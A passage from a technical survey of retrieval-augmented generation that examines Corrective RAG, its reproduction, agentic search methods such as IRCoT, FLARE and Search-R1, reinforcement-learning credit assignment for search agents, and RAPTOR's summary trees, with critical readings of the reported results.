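- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system trims the passages and uses what remains.
- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** neither condition holds. The system uses both the trimmed passages and web results.

These names describe the search, so a question in the Correct group can still get a wrong answer.

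For PopQA, the thresholds are 0.59 and −0.99. Here are three invented outcomes for the question of when the Harrow Street footbridge opened:

| What the search returns | Scores | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Local history, repair notice, other town | 0.82, −0.35, −0.97 | Correct |
| Repair notice, other town, a page on bridge design | −0.35, −0.97, −0.995 | Ambiguous |
| Three pages about dental bridges | −0.992, −0.996, −0.998 | Incorrect |

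If one of the dental pages had scored −0.98, the action would have been Ambiguous. Real searches fall below the −0.99 floor fairly often, even though the scale ends at −1. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran the released evaluator on 1,385 PopQA questions, and 252 (18%) fell in the Incorrect group. This is probably because the training targets push the score of any clearly irrelevant passage towards −1.

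In their other tests, Yan and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.5 and −0.91 for health claims and science questions, and at 0.95 and −0.91 for biographies. Anyone using a new document collection would probably also have to find suitable values by experiment.

### Trimming passages and searching the web

To trim a passage, the system splits it into strips of a few sentences, each ideally holding one piece of information. A passage of one or two sentences stays whole. The evaluator scores each strip's relevance to the question. The system drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps up to five of the highest-scoring strips that remain, and joins them in their original order.

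The local history might yield a strip about the old mill (−0.7), one about the council's funding (−0.2) and one about the opening in 1931 (0.9). The generator would receive only the funding and opening strips. The cutoff is low enough to keep the funding strip despite its negative score.

For a web search, ChatGPT first reduces the question to at most three keywords, so "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation". The system sends these to Google, opens the pages it finds, giving priority to Wikipedia, and uses the evaluator to pick out relevant paragraphs. This is the same small model that judges the original passages, so if it wrongly rejects a certain kind of passage from the collection, it may reject the same kind from the web.

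### Results with and without correction

Yan and colleagues used both ordinary Llama 2 7B and the version Asai and colleagues had trained for Self-RAG as generators. They also combined their method with Self-RAG by giving Self-RAG the corrected text instead of the raw passages. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Generator and method | PopQA, rare subjects | Biographies (FActScore) | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
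|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain RAG | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 47.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| Self-RAG's model, plain RAG | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Self-RAG's model, Corrective RAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Self-RAG with correction | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

Corrective RAG beat plain RAG in all eight comparisons. Adding correction to Self-RAG also raised its score by about seven points on PopQA and five on biographies, so the two kinds of checking aren't fully redundant. The gain was two points on PubHealth, and there was none on ARC-Challenge.

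The largest gain, almost 37 points on PubHealth, is probably the least informative about factual accuracy. Random guessing would get about half of true-or-false claims right, so a score of 39.0 suggests the model often failed to answer in the required form. Yan and colleagues noticed this problem with ordinary Llama 2, which frequently wrote neither "true" nor "false".

The biography baselines also look weak. Asai and colleagues had reported a FActScore of 78.0 for ordinary Llama 2 7B with plain retrieval, compared with 44.9 here. Corrective RAG scored below 78.0 with both generators, and only the two Self-RAG rows are above it. The two teams may have given the model different text, since Asai and colleagues added web results for biographies.

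*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a smaller gain on PopQA in its current version than when it first appeared. In the January 2024 version, correction raised the score of plain RAG with Self-RAG's model from 40.3 to 59.3, a gain of 19.0 points. In the current version, it raises the score from 52.8 to 59.8, a gain of 7.0. Nearly all of the difference comes from the higher plain RAG score.

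### Where the gain comes from

Yan and colleagues also made the system take the same action for every PopQA question. These runs, along with a run of plain RAG with web results, show how much each part contributes.

| What the system does | Llama 2 7B | Self-RAG's model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Plain RAG with web results added | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Always discards the passages and searches the web | 47.0 | 48.5 |
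| Always trims the passages | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| Always trims the passages and searches the web | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| Chooses an action by score | 54.9 | 59.8 |

With Self-RAG's model, filtering sentences accounts for 3.9 of the seven points. Searching the web for every question adds 1.3, and choosing the action by score adds the last 1.8. With ordinary Llama 2, the three gains are 1.9, 0.3 and 2.2 points. Deciding when to correct, the idea that gives the method its name, therefore adds about two points on this test. An operator could get a good part of the benefit by filtering sentences, without a web search.

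Yan and colleagues use the second row to argue that the gain comes from the correction mechanism and not simply from extra information. The figures support this if "correction" includes trimming, since raw web results added less than two points to plain RAG.

Replacing the passages every time did worse than plain RAG, unsurprisingly, since many of the original searches had succeeded. But keeping bad passages did little harm once the system also had web results. When Yan and colleagues merged the Incorrect group into the Ambiguous one, accuracy with Self-RAG's model fell by only 0.3 points, or about four questions, presumably because trimming had already removed most of the irrelevant text.

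The wording of the web search mattered more. Sending Google the original question instead of keywords cost 3.6 points with the same model.

### The 2026 reproduction

Yalavarthi rebuilt the system from free components. The rebuilt version kept the original evaluator but used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, as the generator. It also used Wikipedia's search instead of Google, and fixed rules instead of ChatGPT to extract the search terms.

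Accuracy on PopQA was 51.4% with plain RAG and 54.4% with correction. On ARC-Challenge, it was 84.8% and 85.2%, a difference of about five questions out of 1,172. Yan and colleagues had found gains of 10 to 15 points on ARC-Challenge, but their generators started from much lower scores. Phi-3-mini can already answer most of these science questions without retrieval, which leaves little for retrieval to add.

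Part of the three-point gain on PopQA may also come from a difference in the passages each system could use. Plain RAG received only the top passage, while Corrective RAG could choose strips from all the retrieved passages. Each figure comes from a single run.

The results by action seem more impressive at first:

| Action | Share of PopQA questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
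| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

Yalavarthi reports the difference between the 78.1% and plain RAG's 51.4% as an improvement of 26.7 points. The comparison is misleading because the 51.4% covers all the questions, while the 78.1% covers only those for which the search seems to have gone well. Plain RAG would also do better on that easier group. It could have matched the 78.1% there and still scored 51.4% overall by getting 19.5% of the remaining questions right. Corrective RAG got 26.0% of the remaining questions right, so its entire three-point overall gain could have come from those questions. A fair test would score both systems on the same group of questions, but the reproduction doesn't include one.

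The high accuracy in the Correct group shows that the evaluator can separate easier questions from harder ones. A system could use this, for example, to decide when to warn the reader or decline to answer.

Accuracy was, perhaps surprisingly, higher in the Incorrect group than in the Ambiguous one. In this reproduction, Phi-3-mini apparently answered the Incorrect questions from memory, without a web search. It got 73% of the questions about countries right and 55% of those about sports, but none of those about authors, composers or directors. Mallen and colleagues had also found that models can often guess a country from a name. The headline accuracy of 54.4% therefore seems to come from a system that trimmed and discarded passages but never replaced them.

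Adding Wikipedia search raised accuracy in the Ambiguous group from 19.3% to 23.0%, or about 14 more correct answers. That alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 55.4%, but the reported total fell to 53.2%. For the group and overall figures both to be right, the other two groups would have had to lose about 30 correct answers between them, and a search added only for Ambiguous questions should not have affected those groups. The reproduction is therefore poor evidence either for or against the web search.

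### An evaluator that matches names

Yan and colleagues report that the evaluator judged search results correctly 84.3% of the time on PopQA, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. But the evaluator had been trained on thousands of questions built from the same templates, so this comparison doesn't show that it recognises relevance in general.

Yalavarthi examined nine of the evaluator's decisions with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each word raised or lowered a model's output. The evaluator seemed to rely mainly on matching names. When a question about Henry Feilden's occupation was paired with his Wikipedia article, "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 and "occupation" raised it by 0.109. With a passage about mitochondria instead, "Henry" lowered the score by 0.280. For "Who directed Titanic?", the evaluator gave a low score to a passage containing the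 right answer, and the first part of the film's title strongly lowered the score. PopQA's training questions may include too few such titles.

Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but some results from larger samples fit the same explanation. On PopQA's questions about religion, the evaluator chose Correct more often than any other action, yet the system got only 5% of them right. An evaluator that matches names would accept a page about the right person even if the page never mentions that person's religion.

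Science questions rarely name a person, and the evaluator labeled 88.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions Ambiguous. The thresholds may account for some of this, because Yalavarthi kept the PopQA values, which leave a wider Ambiguous range than the ones Yan and colleagues used for ARC-Challenge. Either way, an evaluator that gives nearly every question the same label isn't useful for choosing between actions.

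### Finding the fault before repairing it

Corrective RAG responds to every failed search by searching another source. Some newer methods first try to identify what is missing or what went wrong.

A system can replace irrelevant passages while keeping the total number fixed. *Replace, Don't Expand* (Lahmy and Yozevitch, 2025) describes one such system, SEAL-RAG. It lists the facts in the current passages, compares them with what the question requires, and searches for the missing fact with a narrow query such as "Blur band Parklife release year". Any new passage replaces the least useful old one. On HotpotQA with three passages, SEAL-RAG answered 3 to 13 percentage points more questions correctly than a version of Self-RAG built from prompts.

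On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, Lahmy and Yozevitch report that 96% of SEAL-RAG's passages came from pages the answer depends on, compared with 22% for Corrective RAG. This comparison needs caution because their Corrective RAG did not use the trained T5 evaluator, and the measure matches page titles, so a useful web page may count as a miss. The 96% is also hard to reconcile with all five passage slots being filled, since questions in this dataset depend on two or four pages.

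*SKILL-RAG* by Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), which is unrelated to the 2025 system of the same name, uses small classifiers to estimate from the generator's internal activations whether its answer is right. The classifiers need known answers only during training. If the answer seems wrong, the system prompts the generator to identify the problem and choose one of four responses: reword the query, split the question, search for a specific missing detail, or stop.

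In one example, a user asks when the new *My Hero Academia* film comes out, and the first search finds only the American release. Probing-RAG, an earlier method with similar classifiers but no diagnosis, then retrieves pages about a Japanese rock band. Skill-RAG rewrites the query to ask for the Japanese release date in 2018 and finds July 5, the reference answer. The question never mentioned Japan, though, so the rewrite succeeded partly because it matched the benchmark's interpretation.

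With Gemma 2 9B as the generator, Skill-RAG raised accuracy over Probing-RAG from 38.9% to 52.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 13.9% to 20.0% on MuSiQue. On the three question sets that supplied the classifiers' training data, the gains were at most 1.4 points. Part of the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA reflects a weak baseline, because Probing-RAG scored lower there than Gemma did without retrieval (44.5%). Exact match rose much less, by 2.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.2 on MuSiQue. Neither score separates wrong answers from abstentions, so it isn't clear whether the option to stop reduced false statements.

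*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repairs longer records in which a model has alternated between reasoning and searching. A fine-tuned model reads the whole record, finds the earliest mistake and assigns it to one of four types. The system keeps everything before that mistake and repairs only the rest.

| Type of error | Repair | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer | 39.5% |
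| Sufficient evidence, faulty reasoning | Reason again from the same passages | 24.1% |
| Good query, poor search results | Reword the query and retrieve more passages | 17.1% |
| Query based on a mistaken assumption | Make a new search plan | 13.1% |

Missing evidence was behind about three quarters of the failures, and those failures were also the hardest to repair. With Qwen3-8B and a standard reason-and-search design, Doctor-RAG repaired 21.8% of failed answers across three multi-hop datasets. Starting again repaired 12.2%, and RAG-Critic, an earlier method that plans a new attempt, repaired 13.9%. Doctor-RAG's local repair was also faster than starting again, processing all the HotpotQA failures in 308 seconds rather than 713.

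However, Doctor-RAG works only on answers already known to be wrong, and its diagnosis model is given the correct answer while it looks for the mistake. A deployed system has neither piece of information. The scoring is also lenient on errors of form, where the original answer was right in substance and involved no hallucination. The system can propose ten or more versions of the answer and succeeds if any of them matches. Roughly a quarter of all repairs were of this type. The method is better suited to developers with a test set than to live correction.

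The diagnosis is also hard to verify. Doctor-RAG's model agreed with a larger model's labels 81.3% of the time, but the larger model could also be wrong about the cause. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They spoiled the search results at a chosen step, let Claude Haiku 4.5 continue, and then tested whether several diagnostic methods could identify the step. When the fault was at the second or third step of a three-step question, no method found it in more than 48% of the failures, even though the methods had access to the correct answer. A simple rule found 91% of the faults at the first step, but only because it picked the first step almost every time. Pothuru and colleagues label this rule "Doctor-RAG", but it lacks the trained diagnosis model in Jiao and colleagues' system, so its failure at later steps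 isn't evidence against that system.

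## What changes when the model decides each search step?

Corrective RAG repairs a search that went wrong. But a multi-hop question often needs a second search even when the first went well, because the first result contains the terms needed for the next query. A system's designer can program these further searches in advance or leave them to the model.

Tang and colleagues classify systems by who controls the sequence. A program that searches after every sentence contains a loop, but the designer fixed that loop. In what they call agentic RAG, the model itself chooses at run time whether to search, what to ask and when to stop. Mishra and colleagues write this choice as

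$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid M_t),\qquad a_t\in\{\text{search},\ \text{reason},\ \text{use a tool},\ \text{stop}\}$$

M<sub>t</sub> is the working memory at step t, which holds the question, the retrieved passages and the model's reasoning so far. The model, π<sub>θ</sub>, gives each possible action a probability, and the system draws the next action, a<sub>t</sub>, according to these probabilities. The system then adds the result to the memory and repeats the cycle until the model stops or reaches a step limit.

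### Three early methods on one question

The first widely cited methods left only part of this control to the model. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, illustrate theirs, IRCoT, with the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster. The Wikipedia text that this question retrieves doesn't give the country, and the question doesn't name the manufacturer, whose page would. IRCoT gets there in rounds:

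1. The program searches with the question and finds text about the roller coaster.
2. The model reads it and writes one sentence, saying that Mack Rides made Lost Gravity.
3. The program searches with that sentence and finds text about Mack Rides.
4. The model writes that Mack Rides is a German company.
5. The program searches again with the new sentence, and the model writes that the answer is Germany.

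The loop ends when the model writes "answer is" or after eight steps. The model then answers the question from scratch, using all the paragraphs collected, up to 15.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which searches only when the model's confidence seems low. The model first drafts its next sentence without retrieved passages. Suppose it drafts "Lost Gravity was built by Vekoma, a Dutch company", and gives "Vekoma" and "Dutch" probabilities below a set threshold. The program removes those words, searches with the rest, and has the model rewrite the sentence from the results. If every word had been above the threshold, the program would have kept the draft without searching.

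*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) uses a small trained classifier to choose between answering from memory, searching once, and running a loop like IRCoT's. The classifier makes this choice before any search, based only on the question. The Lost Gravity question needs the loop, but it names only one thing and looks like a simple lookup, so the classifier could easily send it to a single search.

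| Method | Whether to search | What to ask | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | After every sentence | The sentence just written | At "answer is", or after eight steps |
| FLARE | When a drafted word has a low probability | The draft without its doubtful words, or a question about them | When the answer is complete |
| Adaptive-RAG | A classifier decides in advance | The question, then IRCoT's sentences if it loops | After no search, one search, or IRCoT's loop |
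| Search-R1 (2025) | The model decides | A query the model writes | When the model answers, or after four actions |

### What repeated searching gained

With GPT-3, IRCoT scored 7 F1 points higher than a single search on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and 13 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It showed no gain on a fourth dataset, IIRC, probably because GPT-3 had already learned much of what those questions asked.

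Trivedi and colleagues also counted false statements, which few of these studies do. They checked the model's reasoning on 40 questions from each set. Compared with a single search, IRCoT halved the number of HotpotQA answers with at least one false statement in their reasoning, and cut the number by 40% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The samples are small, but the count includes false steps that still led to a right answer, which accuracy scores don't capture.

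FLARE's exact-match score on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 51.0, compared with 39.4 for one search and 28.2 for none. In the same test, searching with the previous sentence, as IRCoT does, scored 39.0. This seems to contradict IRCoT's own results. One difference is that Jiang and colleagues discarded the old passages after each new search, while IRCoT keeps them, and a multi-hop answer may need both old and new passages.

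More searching didn't always improve accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%. FLARE reached 77.3%, but its results got worse when it searched for more than half of the sentences. FLARE also depends on the model having low confidence in its false sentences, because a sentence written with high confidence never triggers a search.

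Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of choosing between methods. These are their averages for GPT-3.5 over six question sets, three of them multi-hop:

| Method | Accuracy | Search steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 44.3% | 0 |
| One search | 45.3% | 1 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.0% | 1.03 |
| Always looping | 49.7% | 2.81 |
| Perfect choice of method | 58.6% | 0.50 |

Adaptive-RAG nearly matched constant looping with about a third of the steps, though its classifier chose the right category only about 55% of the time. The classifier was worst at identifying questions that the model could answer alone, recognising 31% of them. The perfect chooser beat constant looping by nine points, so the loop must have failed on some questions that a simpler method got right. But the perfect chooser is given the method that will succeed, so it also benefits from lucky guesses by any of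 the three, and a real classifier could not recover the whole difference.

Later tests suggest that a prompted loop can make a weaker model worse. In *Reasoning in Trees*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 600 multi-hop questions. With GPT-4o-mini, IRCoT had an exact match score of 41.0, against 34.5 for plain RAG. With Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, IRCoT scored 31.2, below plain RAG's 37.2. Trivedi and colleagues had found gains even with much smaller models, but they put hand-written examples of good reasoning in the prompt, up to 15 for each question set. Those examples may have supplied some of the reasoning that a less capable model can't do by itself.

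### Search-R1: learning to search from the final answer

Training is another way to get a small model to search well. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, as Ma and colleagues did for their query rewriter, but trains a single model to search, reason and answer.

The prompt instructs the model to reason first and to write a search query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge. When the closing marker appears, the program pauses the model and sends the query to the retriever. It inserts the three best passages into the text between another pair of markers, and the model continues reasoning. The model can then search again or write its final answer between a third pair. If it does neither properly, the program adds an instruction to rethink. The prompt gives no guidance on how to split up a question or when a second search is worthwhile.

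Each attempt at a question therefore mixes the model's own words with text from Wikipedia, and training should change only the model's choices. Search-R1 handles this by masking the retrieved text. For each attempt, training maximizes

$$J=\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big)$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the attempt. I<sub>t</sub> is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one. A<sub>t</sub>, the advantage, is positive when the attempt went better than expected and negative when it went worse. ρ<sub>t</sub> is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping removes any benefit from changing that probability by more than 20% in one update. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, as in the query rewriter of Ma and colleagues.

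Without the mask, a successful attempt would also train the model to reproduce the Wikipedia passages it had received, and a failed one would train it not to, neither of which teaches it to search. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 exact match over seven question sets with the mask and 0.343 without it.

Search-R1 gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no extra credit for searching or for finding the right passage. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, gave their rewriter a separate reward for retrieving the answer. Search-R1's reward also scores an abstention as 0, the same as a false answer, so it encourages guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues describe for benchmarks.

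Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. All the methods that searched used the same retriever and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. These are the exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Question set | Plain RAG | IRCoT | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.349 | 0.224 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | 0.585 | 0.478 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | 0.392 | 0.301 | 0.457 |
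| HotpotQA | 0.299 | 0.133 | 0.433 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.235 | 0.149 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | 0.058 | 0.072 | 0.196 |
| Bamboogle | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.432 |
| Average | 0.304 | 0.239 | 0.431 |

Search-R1 beat plain RAG on every dataset and scored more than three times as high on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps. IRCoT did worse than plain RAG on average, which fits the results of Shi and colleagues for Qwen2.5-14B. With training, therefore, repeated searching helped this model instead of hurting it. Larger models gained more. In the main comparison, the best average with 3 billion parameters was 0.325, against 0.270 for plain RAG. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.479, against 0.281 for plain RAG.

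Some of the gain probably comes from training rather than repeated search. The plain RAG model had no training on these question sets, and learning the form of the reference answers raises exact-match scores. The same kind of training without search raised the 7-billion-parameter model's closed-book average from 0.181 to 0.276. The comparison includes no model that received Search-R1's training but could search only once, so it can't separate the two effects.

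In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the task is to name the birthplace of the singer behind a fragrance called Curious. A model with the same training as Search-R1 but no search misidentified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 searched for the fragrance and found that it was by Britney Spears. It then searched for Spears's birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It also searched for McComb's location, although it already had the state, and then gave the right answer.

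The third search was redundant, and the reward didn't penalize it. Jin and colleagues describe this search as the model verifying its conclusion, but looking up where McComb is doesn't check whether Spears was born there.

### Which search earned the reward?

Reinforcement learning has to decide which parts of an attempt deserve the credit for its result. In GRPO, one of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues used, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt i receives the advantage

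$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

R<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i, and R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of five attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.1 and each wrong one about −0.7. Every token the model generated in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. A search that found the crucial page is therefore penalized if the model later draws the wrong answer from it, and a useless search is rewarded if the model answers correctly without its results. Search-R1's default algorithm, PPO, estimates advantages with a second network, but that network is also trained only on the final reward.

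Using only a single final reward seems to hurt more as the number of search steps grows. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes a system that rewards each round of searching based on how much it improves the current answer. Replacing those rewards with a single final one lowered scores by an average of 3.9% on single-step question sets and 15.2% on multi-hop sets.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, found that this kind of training can improve accuracy while making answers less dependent on evidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 method, and its exact-match score rose on all seven datasets. But the share of its correct answers that appeared in the retrieved text fell from 84.0% before training to 42.9% after on Bamboogle, and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue. On both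 datasets, its searches also retrieved the answer less often, and it increasingly answered from memory. Such answers are harder to check, and relying on memory would be risky with private documents.

Their explanation is a short formula. Suppose n attempts at a question include a share p that found the evidence, and let Δ be the accuracy of those attempts minus the accuracy of the others. The total advantage of the attempts that found the evidence is

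$$\sum_{\text{found}}\hat A_i=\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

Out of ten attempts, five found the evidence, and three of those led to a right answer. The five attempts that did not find the evidence were guesses from memory.

| Right answers with evidence | Right guesses without it | Δ | Total advantage of finding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
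| 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

The searches are equally good in all three rows, but in the last row training pushes the model away from them because guessing worked better. The formula covers only the total credit per attempt, not the full effect on the model's parameters, but it matches the pattern Liu and colleagues observed.

Their remedy adjusts the credit within each attempt. The program checks whether any search result contained the reference answer and whether the final answer was right. If the model found the evidence but answered wrongly, the program reduces the penalty on the searches that led to the evidence and increases the penalty on the answer. If the model answered correctly without evidence that a search could have found, its searches and answer get less credit. No adjustment exceeds 10% of a token's original advantage, so whether the credit is positive or negative still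 depends on the final result. Liu and colleagues argue that such a small change still matters because it always favours searches that find evidence, whereas the ordinary credit for those searches partly cancels out. Without the limit, training became unstable.

| 3-billion-parameter model, average over seven sets | Search-R1 | With adjusted credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 37.4 | 43.1 |
| Searches found the answer | 45.8% | 64.7% |
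| Accuracy when they did | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Correct answers backed by retrieved text | 76.9% | 93.4% |

The model found the answer much more often but was hardly any better at using it. About a third of its answers were still wrong after a successful search. The check for evidence is crude, since a short answer such as a year can appear in a passage by chance. A 30-billion-parameter model had a similar gain of 6.3 points in exact match.

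This remedy can't help when every attempt at a question fails, because all the advantages are then zero and 10% of zero is still zero. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring, after each search, how probable the reference answer becomes for a copy of the model that sees only the question and the documents found so far. A search earns extra credit when the documents gathered from that point on make the answer more probable than in the other attempts, even if the model never gives that answer. A search that returns nothing new can't earn this credit. Excluding the model's own reasoning from the measurement prevents the model from raising its score by hinting at an answer.

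The method gave a useful training signal in more than 97% of the groups where every attempt had failed. It raised average exact match by 4.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model but only one point for a 3-billion-parameter model. Like the other remedies, it needs the correct answer during training and can't show whether a deployed system's latest search was useful.

### Drifting queries

A model that writes its own queries is also sensitive to how the user phrases the question. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, took questions from six sets and produced six altered versions of each, including informal and misspelled ones. Twelve people also rewrote 100 questions from each set. The researchers tested DRAGIN, which resembles FLARE, and Search-o1, which prompts a model to write queries as it reasons.

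In up to 55% of cases, the human rewrites changed whether QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, decided to search. Spelling mistakes lowered its accuracy with Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 63.4% to 50.6%. QwQ-32B was more accurate than an 8-billion-parameter model on the harder questions, but it wasn't consistently more stable.

In one example, the original question asks which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The two versions led QwQ-32B to search as follows:

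| Round | Query after the original question | Query after the rewrite | Similarity | Found evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Director of *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* | The same | 0.99 | Both |
| 2 | Director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* | The same | 1.00 | Both |
| 3 | Birth year of the director of *Harvest* | Director of the *Harvest* movie | 0.85 | Original only |
| 4 | Birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo | Director of the Korean *Harvest* movie | 0.13 | Original only |

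The queries begin to diverge in the third round. The model invented the word "Korean" (*Harvest: 3,000 Years* is an Ethiopian film by Haile Gerima), and this false detail became part of the next search. But by the fourth round the original run was also looking up the wrong director, so similarity to the original queries is an imperfect measure of quality.

The averages show the same general pattern. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the sub-questions became less similar to the original ones over successive rounds, and more searches missed needed documents. After human rewrites, the share of searches that found a needed document dropped markedly in the later rounds. Jang and colleagues conclude that answers rarely recover once the evidence is missing. But the correlation they report between failed searches and lost accuracy has a magnitude of only 0.20, so failed searches explain at most a modest part of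 the loss.

Some of the loss may also come from the rewrites. The answer to the original film question is a film, but the person who rewrote it asked who was born first, which calls for a director's name. A system could answer the rewritten question correctly and still get no credit.

### False statements that become queries

Searching with the model's own sentences can turn an error into a query, as with HyDE's made-up passages. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search with that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. Removing low-probability words from the query raised FLARE's exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 48.8 to 51.0, but this can't catch a false name that the model generates with high probability.

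An early error can also make the rest of the reasoning useless, even if each later step is sound. Trivedi and colleagues asked GPT-3 to name the castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. Without retrieval, it attributed the album to the band The The, gave London as the band's birthplace, and answered with the Tower of London. The performer was Jane Siberry, who was born in Toronto, so the right answer is Casa Loma. IRCoT avoided the mistake because it searched before the model wrote its first sentence. If that search had failed, the next query could have been about The The.

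Shi and colleagues tried to limit such errors by giving the model less control. In their system, RT-RAG, the model drafts five plans that break the question into a tree of sub-questions, and the system keeps a plan with the most common shape. It then answers the sub-questions from the bottom up. For each one, it generates several answers, keeps the most frequent, and rewords the query if the passages are insufficient. With GPT-4o-mini, RT-RAG scored 52.3 on exact match, compared with 41.0 for IRCoT. With Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were 51.3 and 31.2, so the weaker model benefited more from the added structure.

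Voting removes errors that the model makes only occasionally. If the model gives the same false answer each time, that answer wins the vote and goes into the next sub-question.

### Frontier models with and without search

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a frontier model may make fewer mistakes in each round. In a study by do Rosario and colleagues, search cut GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers from more than half to about 2%.

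That search covered prepared files, though. On the open web, a model also has to choose between pages that disagree, and the right page may not appear in the results, so its error rate would probably be higher.

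## How does a tree of summaries answer questions about a whole document?

Repeated searching works when each result supplies the terms for the next query. Some questions don't allow this because the answer is spread across a whole text. In *RAPTOR*, Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) give the example "How did Cinderella reach her happy ending?" They split a 1,500-word version of the tale into passages, and an ordinary embedding retriever returned those about the fairy's magic, the stroke of eleven and the start of the Prince's search. They told GPT-4 to use only the retrieved text, and it replied that it could not tell how the story ended.

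RAPTOR's index also holds summaries of groups of passages. It returned text in which the Prince looks for the owner of a lost glass slipper and finds that it belongs to Cinderella, and GPT-4 then described the ending. GPT-4 also wrote that the two marry, which the published excerpts of that text don't mention, so it may have added this from its training data. A tale this short would fit whole in the prompt, but the method is meant for longer texts, such as books.

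### How RAPTOR builds the tree

1. The system splits the text into passages of about 100 tokens. If a sentence would cross the limit, the whole sentence moves to the next passage.
2. SBERT, an off-the-shelf embedding network, turns each passage into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm groups passages with similar vectors, wherever they stand in the text.
4. GPT-3.5 writes a summary of each cluster.
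5. The system embeds the summaries, then clusters and summarizes them in turn. It stops when there are too few left to cluster.

The passages are the leaves of the tree, and each summary is the parent of the nodes it covers. On average, a summary has 131 tokens and covers 6.7 nodes.

Before clustering the embeddings in step 3, RAPTOR compresses them with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and distances in so many dimensions are a poor guide to which points belong together. RAPTOR does this compression twice, first considering many neighbours of each point to find broad themes, then fewer neighbours to find smaller groups within each theme. Chucri, Azouz and Ott (2024), in *Recursive Abstractive Processing for Retrieval in Dynamic Datasets*, reduce each vector to ten numbers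 in their version.

The clusters come from a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as draws from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

K is the number of clusters. Cluster j has a centre μ<sub>j</sub>, a shape Σ<sub>j</sub> and a weight π<sub>j</sub>, its share of all the points. Expectation-maximization fits the clusters by estimating how likely each point is to belong to each cluster, adjusting the clusters to fit those probabilities, and repeating both steps until little changes.

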